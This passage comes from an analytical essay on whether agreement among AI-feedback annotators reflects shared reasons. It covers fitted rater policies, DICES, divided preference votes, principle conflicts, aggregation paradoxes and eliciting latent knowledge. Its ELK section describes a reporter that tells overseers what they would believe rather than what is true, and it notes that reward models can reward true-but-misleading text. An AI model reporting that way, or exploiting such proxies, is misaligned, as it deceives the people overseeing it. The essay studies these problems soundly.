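| Predicting reactions to edited texts | AI models | Correct on most edited texts |
| Explaining differences in safety ratings (DICES) | 123 people | Several patterns, but no known policies to check them against |

The paper's summary gives the accuracy on AI annotators as over 80%, but the method exceeds 80% for only three of the five models on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix. The 90% figure is for the labels that came with the dataset, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts any one person's labels.

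Even 80% accuracy is modest when annotators mostly agree with each other. On BeaverTails, any two of the AI annotators disagreed on only 10% to 20% of texts, while the fitted policies got 17% to 29% of labels wrong. For at least two of the five annotators, any other AI annotator's labels would probably have predicted theirs better than their own fitted policy did. When a method makes more errors than there are disagreements to explain, some of the differences it finds between annotators may also be errors.

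In the test with a known difference, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one version and drugs as safe in the other. The fitted policies differed as expected, with drug concepts unique to the first version and weapon concepts unique to the second. This was a fairly easy test, because plenty of texts about drugs don't mention weapons, and vice versa.

The test with edited texts was harder. GPT-4o used the concepts that led a fitted policy to label a text unsafe to make small edits so that the policy would label it safe. If the AI annotator relied on the same concepts, its label should have changed too, and it usually did.

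Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the fitted policies identify what actually causes an annotator's decisions. But the edits often changed several things at once. If an edit turns bomb-making instructions into a cake recipe, it removes the weapon, the dangerous chemicals and the danger itself, so a changed label doesn't reveal which of them the annotator cared about. (Some edits did too little, such as adding a note that the text was fictional.)

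### Safety ratings from 123 people

The human ratings came from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 people in the US rated the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, somebody tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters judged the chatbot's last reply, and safety experts also labeled every conversation.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to each person's ratings and to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that only the person had. They describe three patterns:

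- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the *user* said, even when the chatbot replied safely.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

They see the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as reasonable readings of an unclear policy. The misunderstanding may not have been the raters' fault. Aroyo and colleagues describe several of the questions as about whether "the conversation" contains something harmful. If the raters saw similar wording, it would be natural for them to judge the whole exchange.

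Carelessness could also explain some of the unusual rules. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously quickly or giving every conversation the same rating. Oesterling and colleagues seem to have kept those 19, because they report 43,050 ratings, which is 123 raters times 350 conversations.

They also compared demographic groups by fitting rules to each group's majority ratings. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The rule fitted to Millennials' ratings combined three concepts: false claims presented as true, a kind and empathetic chatbot, and a change of subject.

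The Millennials may have wanted the chatbot to correct the user. Probably none of them objected to its kindness, and "kind and empathetic" may be in the rule only because it helped separate this conversation from others they considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

DICES offers a way to check some of these rules, which were fitted only to the overall ratings. Raters also answered questions about particular problems, such as bias and misinformation, and Aroyo and colleagues treat a "yes" to any of them as an explanation of why the conversation is unsafe. If Millennials who rejected the Mount Everest reply also answered "yes" about misinformation, that would support the idea that they wanted a correction.

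### Different policies that fit the same labels

Correlated cues cause false agreement and also make that agreement hard to detect by fitting policies. If every false statement in a batch is also meant to mislead, as in the ten lies that Ruth and Ivan labeled, the two cues have identical scores, and no regression can identify which cue either of them used, however many such statements they label.

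If the cues are highly but not perfectly correlated, the regression can still separate them with enough data. Suppose Maya, whose consistency is 0.8, rates 30 statements. On a scale where her weight on falsehood is 0.8 and her weight on intent is 0, the estimate for intent would typically be off by about 0.11 if the cues were uncorrelated and by about 0.26 if they correlated at 0.9. She would have to rate more than five times as many statements in the correlated case to get equally precise weights.

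Oesterling and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they compared groups. Some rules that seemed unique to one group were other ways of describing conversations that both groups had rated the same. So they checked how often a group's unique rules applied to the conversations on which it disagreed with another group. This helps avoid mistaking different descriptions of the same ratings for disagreement. But it can't detect false agreement, because two groups could use different criteria and still rate all 350 conversations the same.

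Researchers can solve this problem by altering items to separate the cues. They could rewrite one of the dealers' lies as a misleading truth, then as a sincere mistake. If Ruth goes by falsehood and makes a mistake on one label in ten, five clear examples of misleading truths are enough to show that she isn't going by intent, because the chance that she would call most of them deceptive is less than 1%.

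Ordinary statements are much less efficient. With a correlation of 0.9, the cues point to different labels on only about one statement in seven, so a researcher would need about 35 statements to find five where they differ. Most of those five would also be borderline cases, such as statements that are slightly misleading but not quite false, and people are most likely to make mistakes on these.

Researchers can also design a whole batch so that the cues vary independently. Doherty and colleagues describe a reenactment of the negotiations over a 1971 strike at Dow Chemical. Each contract covered four issues, including wages and the number of strikers to be recalled, with five options for each issue. The researchers drew 25 of the 625 possible contracts at random for the negotiators to rate.

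In a random draw, a large wage increase is no more likely to come with a short contract than with a long one, so it is easier to see which issue a negotiator cares about. The fitted policies showed that the negotiators didn't understand the other side's priorities, though after years of bargaining they had been confident that they did. Their descriptions of their own priorities weren't very accurate either.

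Such items may be unrealistic, however, and people might judge an implausible contract differently from one they would expect to see. Changing one feature of a text also often changes others. To make a false claim true, for instance, a researcher may have to make it vaguer. It is safer to write several versions of each change and see whether the annotator reacts to all of them in the same way.

### Labeling the same items twice

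Altered items help researchers detect false agreement, and researchers can detect false disagreement by asking annotators to label some items twice. For example, the study of faculty salaries repeated 25 of its 175 profiles.

If Maya's deviations from her policy are random, her labels on two occasions will match only 72% of the time, as often as they match Leo's. She can't be expected to agree with him more than she agrees with herself, so their 72% agreement is not evidence that their policies differ. Ruth and Ivan agree more often, on 86% of items, but each would repeat their own labels perfectly, so their disagreements on the other 14% can't be slips.

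Having annotators label the same items twice also helps to interpret a low R. If an annotator's judgments don't follow the fitted policy closely but are nearly identical the second time, the annotator is probably relying on something that the researcher didn't score. The two sessions need to be far enough apart that annotators don't just remember their answers.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* builds repeated labeling into a general framework that separates four reasons why labels vary. It illustrates them with two imaginary annotators who each decide, on two occasions, whether a statement is offensive:

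| Source of variation | Statement | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | "You're being ridiculous." | One annotator says "offensive" both times and the other "not offensive" both times. |
| Ambiguous item | "Oh, that's just perfect." | Both change their answers. |
| Annotator's tendency | "Whatever you say, boss." | Both think sarcasm is offensive, but one misses it both times. |
| Momentary inconsistency | "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Neither finds it offensive, but one labels it "offensive" once by mistake. |

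The first and third rows contain the same labels, with one annotator saying "offensive" twice and the other saying "not offensive" twice. Repeating the task therefore can't show whether an annotator is using a different standard or has a persistent blind spot. The framework distinguishes the two by whether annotators still endorse their labels when they review them later.

The paper applies the framework to VariErr, whose annotators reviewed their own and one another's labels and explanations. Whether annotators rejected their own work depended much more on the annotator than on the item. On a scale measuring how much the odds of rejection vary, the standard deviation was 1.19 across annotators and 0.05 across items. The paper concludes that disagreement in VariErr mostly reflects stable differences between people rather than items that are hard for everyone.

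This is weak evidence for a general conclusion because there were only four annotators, and the framework's own test suggests the opposite. The test is based on who accepted whose labels. If people interpret the task differently, acceptance should depend much more on the labeler, and on the particular pairing of labeler and judge, than on the item. The variances were 0.02 for labelers and 0.23 for pairings, compared with 0.94 for items.

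The largest variance, 1.16, was for judges, which means that some annotators accepted more labels than others. A judge who accepts fewer labels may interpret the task differently, or may apply the same criteria more strictly. Even the variance of 0.23 is hard to interpret, because the 16 pairings include four in which annotators judged their own work, and people may judge their own work more leniently.

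Better data could fix most of these problems. But the framework defines interpretation by the label an annotator thinks is correct, so it can't detect different reasons for the same label. Ruth and Ivan would call all ten lies "deceptive" in both sessions and endorse their labels on review, so the framework would show no difference between them.

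## What does label agreement show about human feedback on edge cases?

Suppose Ruth and Ivan start rating listings that a chatbot writes for used cars. They compare 1,000 pairs, each with an honest listing and one containing a blatant lie, and both always prefer the honest one. A developer might conclude that their feedback is a good guide to unusual listings too. That conclusion takes three steps:

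1. Ruth and Ivan agree on ordinary pairs, so they are using the same criterion.
2. They are using the same criterion, so they would agree on unusual pairs.
3. They would agree on unusual pairs, so a reward model trained on ordinary pairs will score unusual listings the way they would.

The first step fails when features that usually occur together occur separately. In the 1,000 pairs, the dishonest listing was always both false and misleading. Suppose one listing contains nothing false but is worded to hide a crash, and the other discloses the crash but gives the wrong year for the last service. Ruth prefers the first because it contains no false statements, while Ivan prefers the second because nothing in it seems designed to mislead.

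The second step can fail because people with the same criterion may set different thresholds for it or apply it inconsistently.

The third can fail even if the raters would agree. If Ruth and Ivan both cared only about whether a listing misleads, their 1,000 choices would still fit the rule "avoid false statements," because none of the rated pairs included a true but misleading listing. If the reward model learned that rule instead, it would score such listings well, and a chatbot trained with it could learn to write them.

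The inference is sound for many unusual items. A lie about a hot-air balloon is unusual, but it is false and misleading in the same way as a lie about a car, so Ruth and Ivan will agree about it. The inference is also more reliable when some of the ordinary items already separate the features, or when the raters follow the same explicit rule, such as a speed limit. Edge cases can also be common, as honest mistakes are in car listings.

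### Split votes

Some evidence about what annotators care about comes from pairs of AI answers on which they disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets of people's choices between such answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

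The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements into ten causes, and a pair could have more than one. These are the eight most common:

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for comparing two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
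| Errors | A wrong or made-up answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Type of refusal | Apologizing and correcting the user, or making a general point | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |

The researchers inferred these causes from the answers, not from explanations by the raters. Some raters may have had other reasons, such as choosing a short answer because the long one contained a mistake. When three of the researchers independently sorted new examples, their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were 0.59 and 0.58.

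The same features presumably also influence raters who agree, but a list of causes of disagreement can't show how often raters choose the same answer for different reasons.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the data. One type predicted each answer's score on a five-point scale, using combined ratings from HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was:

- 1.57 points when the raters agreed on which answer was better
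- 1.22 points when their preferences diverged
- 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other

The gap was larger for the most divided pairs than for divided pairs in general, though ideally it would have been close to zero. These models were small by current standards, but a 27-billion-parameter model from the same period had a similar problem. Even on pairs that most raters had called a tie, it gave its higher-scoring answer a 76% chance of winning on average.

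Majority voting explains part of this, because it turns a three-to-one vote into the same training example as a unanimous one. Keeping all four votes would help in principle, because the standard formula would then fit a three-to-one vote best with a score difference of about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance that a rater prefers the winning answer. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models on every vote, the models still didn't reliably distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

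Even an exact figure of 75% would not show why the raters chose as they did. Three raters might care about accuracy and one about length, or all four might waver and each pick the winning answer three times out of four. If one answer in the next pair is both more accurate and shorter, the first group will all choose it, but the second group probably won't be unanimous.

Some developers remove pairs on which raters disagree. The original HelpSteer2 release excluded examples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their study. Removing these pairs makes the remaining labels look more reliable, but it also removes many of the edge cases that would show how the raters differ.

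### When principles conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured which considerations win when they point to different answers. They started with 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty," and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each one, or whether neither did. Every pair of responses then belongs to one of three groups:

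- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favor different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either response.

For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. Raters who rank helpfulness and referral differently will disagree on this pair but can still agree on every consensus pair.

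The researchers applied this test to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The principles conflicted on only 15% to 20% of pairs, so two raters can have high overall agreement even if they often disagree on those pairs. If they agreed on 95% of the other pairs but only half of the conflicts, and conflicts made up 15% of the data, they would agree on 88% of all pairs. If they took opposite sides in every conflict, they would still agree on 81%.

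For each pair of principles, Buyl and colleagues calculated how often the human label matched one rather than the other. They used these results to rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players by their results against each other. In HH-RLHF, labels most often matched the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They least often matched being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, but no principle was matched every time or never matched.

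Buyl and colleagues conclude that "the human annotator" makes full use of the freedom to choose between principles, but this annotator is a composite of everyone who labeled the dataset. Suppose "be helpful" wins 30% of its conflicts with "reject cruelty." The combined labels would look the same whether every rater sided with helpfulness 30% of the time, depending on the details, or 30% of raters always did. The raters could share a concept of a good answer in the first case, but would have different priorities in the second.

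The priorities also depend on the question raters are asked. PKU-SafeRLHF contains separate judgments of which response is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. The 21 principles form 210 pairs. The ranking based on overall preference put 54 of these pairs (about 26%) in the opposite order from the ranking based on helpfulness, and 67 (about 32%) in the opposite order from the ranking based on safety. A rater who takes "better" to mean "safer" would apply quite different priorities from one who takes it to mean "more helpful."

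Human labels went against a consensus of the principles on 28.9% of consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 14% to 20% in PKU-SafeRLHF. These choices may not be arbitrary, although Buyl and colleagues call them that. A consensus can consist of one principle that favors a response and 20 that are irrelevant to it, and a rater may have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21.

GPT-4o could also have misjudged what a principle favors. When the researchers used it as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o's own judgments had produced that consensus. Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against it 7% to 16% of the time.

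Reward models learned the raters' combined priorities fairly well. The two that the researchers trained on each dataset reversed 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles. But when the researchers used these reward models to train chatbots, the chatbots' priorities stayed far from the raters':

| Share of pairs of principles in the opposite order from human labels | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
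| Llama-3 8B before training | 69% | 51% |
| Llama-3 8B after training | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B before training | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B after training | 44% | 48% |

A random order would reverse about half of the pairs. Buyl and colleagues suggest that this type of training may not be enough to pass on human priorities. But they measured the chatbots' priorities by asking them which of two responses was better, and the training changes what a chatbot writes. A chatbot could learn to write safer answers without getting better at comparing answers it didn't write.

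### Inconsistent annotators

If a rater's choices change from one day to the next, there may be no stable criterion to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such changes in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

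In PRISM, some people scored exactly the same exchange more than once. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, or 57%, the person had no real preference. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't apply to all ratings. A score may also depend on which other responses the person had just seen.

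PluriHarms compared each person's ratings within three pairs of prompts that it treated as equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

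A gap of 100 is hard to defend, but whether two prompts are equivalent depends partly on a person's concept of harm. Someone who judges by apparent intent might see the first request as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering, and consistently rate them somewhat differently.

Across all the similar prompts, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of comparisons in PluriHarms and 20% in PRISM. The PRISM figure is doubtful because Ghafouri and colleagues also report an average difference of 23.7 points. If 80% of differences were below 15 points, the other 20% would have to average at least about 59. But differences in the 44 repeated exchanges averaged only 35.

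The researchers then tested whether inconsistency affects the majority's verdict. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's summary says that filtering also shifts average ratings by over 13 points. That seems to be the gap between the halves. Removing the less consistent half would shift the average by only about 6.6.)

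The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so filtering for consistency tends to keep people who rate everything as harmful. This could explain part of the strong correlation between inconsistency and lower harm ratings (−0.65). Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some closely divided prompts, so only flips beyond the number expected from random removal are evidence about inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

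Consistency also doesn't show that annotators share a concept. The researchers point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If each sticks to one meaning, a consistency check won't detect the difference. Such a check would keep Ruth and Ivan, even though they have different criteria for deception. It might remove Maya and Leo, who share a criterion but apply it inconsistently.

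### Feedback that includes reasons

Several preference datasets also record why people preferred an answer. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators wrote justifications averaging about 100 words. The researchers counted how many contained words associated with five attributes, such as correctness and complexity. Only 0.6% of the justifications contained words about complexity, and the researchers concluded that complexity barely affects people's preferences.

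That doesn't follow, because people often rely on features they don't mention, as in the earlier study of fruit, berries and bicycles. The counts also depend on the method. When the HelpSteer2-Preference researchers had a language model read the justifications, it found each attribute in a much higher proportion of them.

How much annotators can write also affects what they mention. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators wrote only one or two sentences, averaging 215 characters instead of 483, and fewer of their justifications mentioned each attribute. Justifications in languages other than English were shorter still, at 144 characters, and mentioned the attributes even less often.

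These counts describe a whole dataset. They don't measure rationale agreement, which would require comparing the justifications of people who judged the same pair.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is better suited to such comparisons. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical annotator completed 26 conversations. The researchers also generated more varied answers than a model usually gives, because its usual answers are too similar to reveal what different people want. The added variety should separate features more often than ordinary sampling does.

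OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, a document describing how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the language model's rankings about 80% of the time.

Researchers also used the explanations to draft changes to the Spec, and used a model to judge whether the explanations supported each change. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding whether comments on particular conversations support a general rule is "not an exact science." Two people who like the same response for different reasons could easily disagree about a rule based on it, so OpenAI would have to ask people about the rule itself to find out whether they support it.

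Participants also rated possible criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these into a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the response to warn about legal risks, state a clear moral objection and keep a neutral tone.

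Two annotators could rank the same response first, one for its legal warning and the other for its moral objection. If the manager were choosing a captain for an informal sports team instead, the legal reason would probably no longer apply, while the moral one still would.

Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For the hiring prompt, this version keeps the legal warning but drops both the moral objection and the neutral tone, perhaps because those two conflict. The short and full versions predicted people's rankings of new responses about equally well, matching individual choices a little over 60% of the time and about three quarters of the crowd's combined ordering.

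This suggests that the dropped criteria made little difference to the new responses. But those responses were all based on one that the crowd had ranked first, so they may not have differed much on the conflicting criteria. The dropped criteria could matter a great deal for a response that combined a strong moral objection with a scolding tone.

Because several participants rated the same ready-made criteria, researchers could measure how closely people's priorities match. They couldn't do this with the criteria participants wrote themselves, since only the person who wrote each one rated it. The prediction results above show only how well everyone's *average* priorities predict choices.

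None of these results directly tests the inference from ordinary to edge cases. A direct test would take pairs of raters who agree on clear items and check whether the pairs with matching reasons also agree more on hard items. Five annotators chose "neutral" for the man with a gun and a dog, then split when they saw the photograph. This example shows how such a disagreement can arise, but it is a single case.

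### What a mismatch of reasons means

The importance of differences in raters' reasons depends on what the developer wants from the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

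| Role | If raters agree for different reasons | On an edge case |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgments | At least one rater may be using a criterion the designers don't share | That rater's label may be wrong |
| Evidence about facts | Agreement may be stronger evidence | Some of the evidence is missing or conflicts |
| Evidence about a community | The mix of reasons is part of what the community thinks | The mix determines how opinion will split |
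| Authority | The decision still counts | Nobody has decided yet |

If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgments, and the designers care about whether a listing misleads, then Ruth's reason is wrong even when her label is right. Agreement with the designers' labels is a weak test of whether a rater shares their reasons. Coyne reports that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the researchers were reluctant to hire anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Ruth would meet that threshold, by the earlier calculation with correlated cues, whenever falsehood and misleading intent had a correlation above 0.71.

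The InstructGPT researchers also answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. That helps only with cases raters recognize as difficult, and Ruth may see nothing difficult about a truthful listing that hides a crash.

When raters judge a question of fact, it can be an advantage for them to have different reasons. Suppose two doctors are each right 80% of the time about whether a patient has a disease. If they rely on different symptoms and their mistakes are independent, they will be right 94% of the time when they agree, compared with 80% if they rely on the same symptom and always make the same mistakes. But on an edge case where one symptom is absent, the doctors who rely on different symptoms may disagree, and resolving the disagreement requires knowing which symptom is more reliable.

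This advantage depends on both people judging the same fact. Ruth and Ivan's agreement would be strong evidence that a listing is deceptive if falsehood and misleading wording were two signs of the same underlying property. But if one of them uses "deceptive" to mean false and the other uses it to mean misleadingly worded, their labels are evidence about two different properties.

Raters can also serve as a sample of public opinion. Suppose 100 representative people all prefer an honest listing to a dishonest one, 60 because it says nothing false and 40 because it doesn't mislead. The unanimous label is an accurate measure of their preference. Suppose that in the next pair, one listing is literally true but misleading, and the other contains a false statement but misleads no one. The same people will split 60 to 40, and no one could have predicted that from the first vote.

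Under the authority model, a decision can be legitimate even if the people who made it had different reasons, as with the lawmakers who supported the same endangered species law. Coyne argues that label agreement is the wrong way to check such decisions, since representatives of the public needn't agree. But the raters chose only between the answers they were shown. When a reward model scores an answer that nobody has voted on, it isn't clear that the score carries the raters' authority, especially if they would have disagreed about that answer.

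Instructions often don't specify a role, as in Coyne's example of asking raters to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless." One rater may follow company policy, another the community's standards and a third their own conscience. Coyne suggests that this "fragmentation" may partly explain why raters often disagree. The fragmentation can be just as great when they agree, since company policy, community standards and conscience will all favor the honest listing over a blatant lie.

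### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same difficulty affects work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Friedl and colleagues (2026) describe as the problem of training an AI agent to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things hidden from the people asking.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through a camera and train a "reporter," a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can supply labels only for scenes they understand. At least two kinds of reporter could match all of those labels:

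- A *direct translator* gives the answer that follows from the system's own information about the vault.
- A *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

Suppose a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes." In the labeled scenes, what looked true was also true, just as the dealers' lies were both false and intentional.

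Even a direct translator needs a human concept to translate into, and labels may not determine which one. Suppose two labelers are asked, "Is the diamond secure?" One takes "secure" to mean that the diamond is in the vault, and the other takes it to mean that no thief can reach it. They agree on every training scene. Then, during a break-in, the system moves the diamond to a stronger vault across town. The honest answer is now "no" in the first labeler's sense and "yes" in the second's, so making the reporter more honest wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

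Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside by focusing on a "narrow" version of ELK, in which a reporter fails only if its answer is unambiguously wrong and the situation is a central example "rather than a border case." Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a central example of undetected robbery, but replacing its atoms one by one over many years is not. In an appendix, they also exclude questions that involve "definitional ambiguity."

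For part of its analysis, the paper assumes that all humans have the same model of the world. It suggests that if people understand different things, each person can label the cases they understand. That works if one labeler knows about cameras and another about locks, but not for Ruth and Ivan, who both fully understand the listing and label it differently.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the narrow version may be enough for safety. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, they write, something has already gone wrong, so an AI system doesn't need to answer correctly in ambiguous cases. This argument is persuasive for questions like whether a diamond was stolen or a person has died, but less so for feedback about whether an answer is deceptive or harmful, because borderline cases are common in a chatbot's ordinary work.

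The argument also depends on somebody noticing that a case is ambiguous. Ruth is sure that the listing that hides a crash is honest, and Ivan is sure that it's dishonest, so neither sees it as a border case. If only one of them labels it, the dataset will contain a confident answer and no sign that the question was unclear.

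## What should be done when labels match but reasons do not?

A project that records why annotators chose their labels has to decide whether to take a majority vote on the labels or to vote on each reason and work out the label from the results. The two methods can produce different labels.

Suppose the guidelines count a chatbot's answer as harmful only if it is both usable, meaning that someone could act on it, and malicious, meaning that it helps someone who plainly intends harm. Ana, Ben and Cara judge one answer:

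| | Usable? | Malicious? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Most annotators label the answer "not harmful." But most also think it is usable, and most think it is malicious, which makes it harmful under the guidelines.

Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a case from a 1993 article by Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. Their votes follow the same pattern as the table, so the defendant wins if the court counts the judges' verdicts and loses if it counts their votes on each issue.

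Ben and Cara agree on the label for opposite reasons, but Ana disagrees with them, so a project might at least review the item. The paradox can also occur when everyone agrees. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three vote no, even though each condition has majority support. Likewise, if an answer had to meet three conditions to count as harmful, annotators could unanimously choose "not harmful" even though a majority thought it met each condition.

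### Voting on labels or on reasons

A better voting method can't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved that no method can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every combination of rational individual views, gives each person equal weight and treats every question alike.

The table shows why. Two people accept "usable," two accept "malicious" and two accept "not both." A method that treats all people equally and all questions equally must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because rejecting "not both" implies that the answer is both usable and malicious when the group has also rejected "usable."

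Groups therefore have to give something up, and annotation projects already do:

- A lead annotator who decides difficult items has more weight than the others.
- Voting on the conditions and deriving the label from them treats the conditions and the label differently.
- Requiring a large majority leaves some items undecided. With three linked questions, consistency requires more than two thirds support, which for three annotators means unanimity. Ana, Ben and Cara would settle nothing.
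- Asking annotators to discuss an item until their views fit together rules out some combinations of views.

If the conditions are matters of fact, voting on each condition can give the right label more often than voting on the labels. Suppose three annotators each judge each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently. When an answer is both usable and malicious, voting on the conditions gives the right label 94% of the time, compared with 91% for voting on the labels. When an answer is usable but not malicious, voting on the labels is slightly better, at 97.7% compared with 97.3%.

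But this only works if a rule connects the conditions to the label. Ruth and Ivan would agree that the ten lies were false and that the dealers meant to mislead, but they would still disagree about which of these makes a statement deceptive, so the project would have to choose. That is appropriate if Ruth and Ivan are supposed to apply the designers' standard, but not if the project wants to know what they themselves count as deceptive.

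People can also reason in the other direction, as List and Pettit point out. Someone who feels sure that an answer is harmless may decide that it can't be usable after all. In that case, the annotator derives the recorded conditions from the label.

### The case for leaving reasons unsettled

Sunstein argues that courts often do better to agree on outcomes without settling the deeper theory. The US Sentencing Commission's seven members, for example, had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. They disagreed about which crimes deserved more punishment, and had no evidence linking small changes in sentences to crime prevention. So they based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

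Sunstein gives seven arguments for such agreements, and three of them apply most directly to annotation:

- **Time.** Judges have to decide many cases quickly, and a complete theory may be too difficult for them to work out.
- **Respect.** People can decide a case without attacking one another's deepest commitments. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world."
- **Room to change.** If courts had adopted a final theory of equality, the law might have frozen at that point. Deciding case by case let them consider later whether discrimination by age or disability resembles discrimination by race.

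The argument about time is strong for annotation, because each VariErr label and explanation took just over three minutes on average. The argument about respect also has some force, since people with different religious views can label an insult without debating their beliefs.

The argument that a project can change its definition later is less convincing here. A project that decides to count true but misleading statements as deceptive can update its old labels only if it recorded whether each statement was false and whether it was misleading. Otherwise, someone has to reread the statements.

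One objection to leaving reasons unsettled is that the agreement gives little guidance in new cases. For example, agreeing on an endangered species law does little to help its supporters decide whether to protect a beetle with no ecological or medical value.

Another objection is that agreement can hide a conflict. People who see a unanimous decision may assume the question is settled, and the disagreement comes out later, when somebody has to apply the decision under pressure. A project is in this position if it trains a chatbot on its raters' labels and only afterward discovers that their reasons differed.

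Sunstein concedes that agreement doesn't guarantee a good result and that the Sentencing Commission may have copied past judges' ignorance or prejudice. He also concedes that people who reason from similar cases may fail to explain which similarities matter, which can be a good reason to look for a more general theory.

Sunstein still expects judges to give a modest reason for each decision, so these arguments don't justify labels without reasons. Asking Ruth whether she objected to a false statement or to misleading wording is like asking a judge which rule applies, and she doesn't have to explain why deception is wrong to answer.

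### Rules and cases in AI alignment

Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, applies this legal debate to AI, starting with a famous example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates, an ambulance or a military truck that will become a memorial. Further definitions would have unclear cases of their own. Hart argued that judges use discretion in unclear cases and that their decisions then guide later ones, so the rule gradually gets its meaning from the cases.

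AI developers have the same difficulty with instructions such as "good for humanity," because the model has to interpret the words. Anthropic's Collective Constitution project let members of the public vote on principles for a model. Caputo objects that this still left the interpretation to the model and overrode large minorities. The paper suggests adding cases:

1. A participant chooses a principle, such as fairness.
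2. A language model writes examples that apply the principle in different situations.
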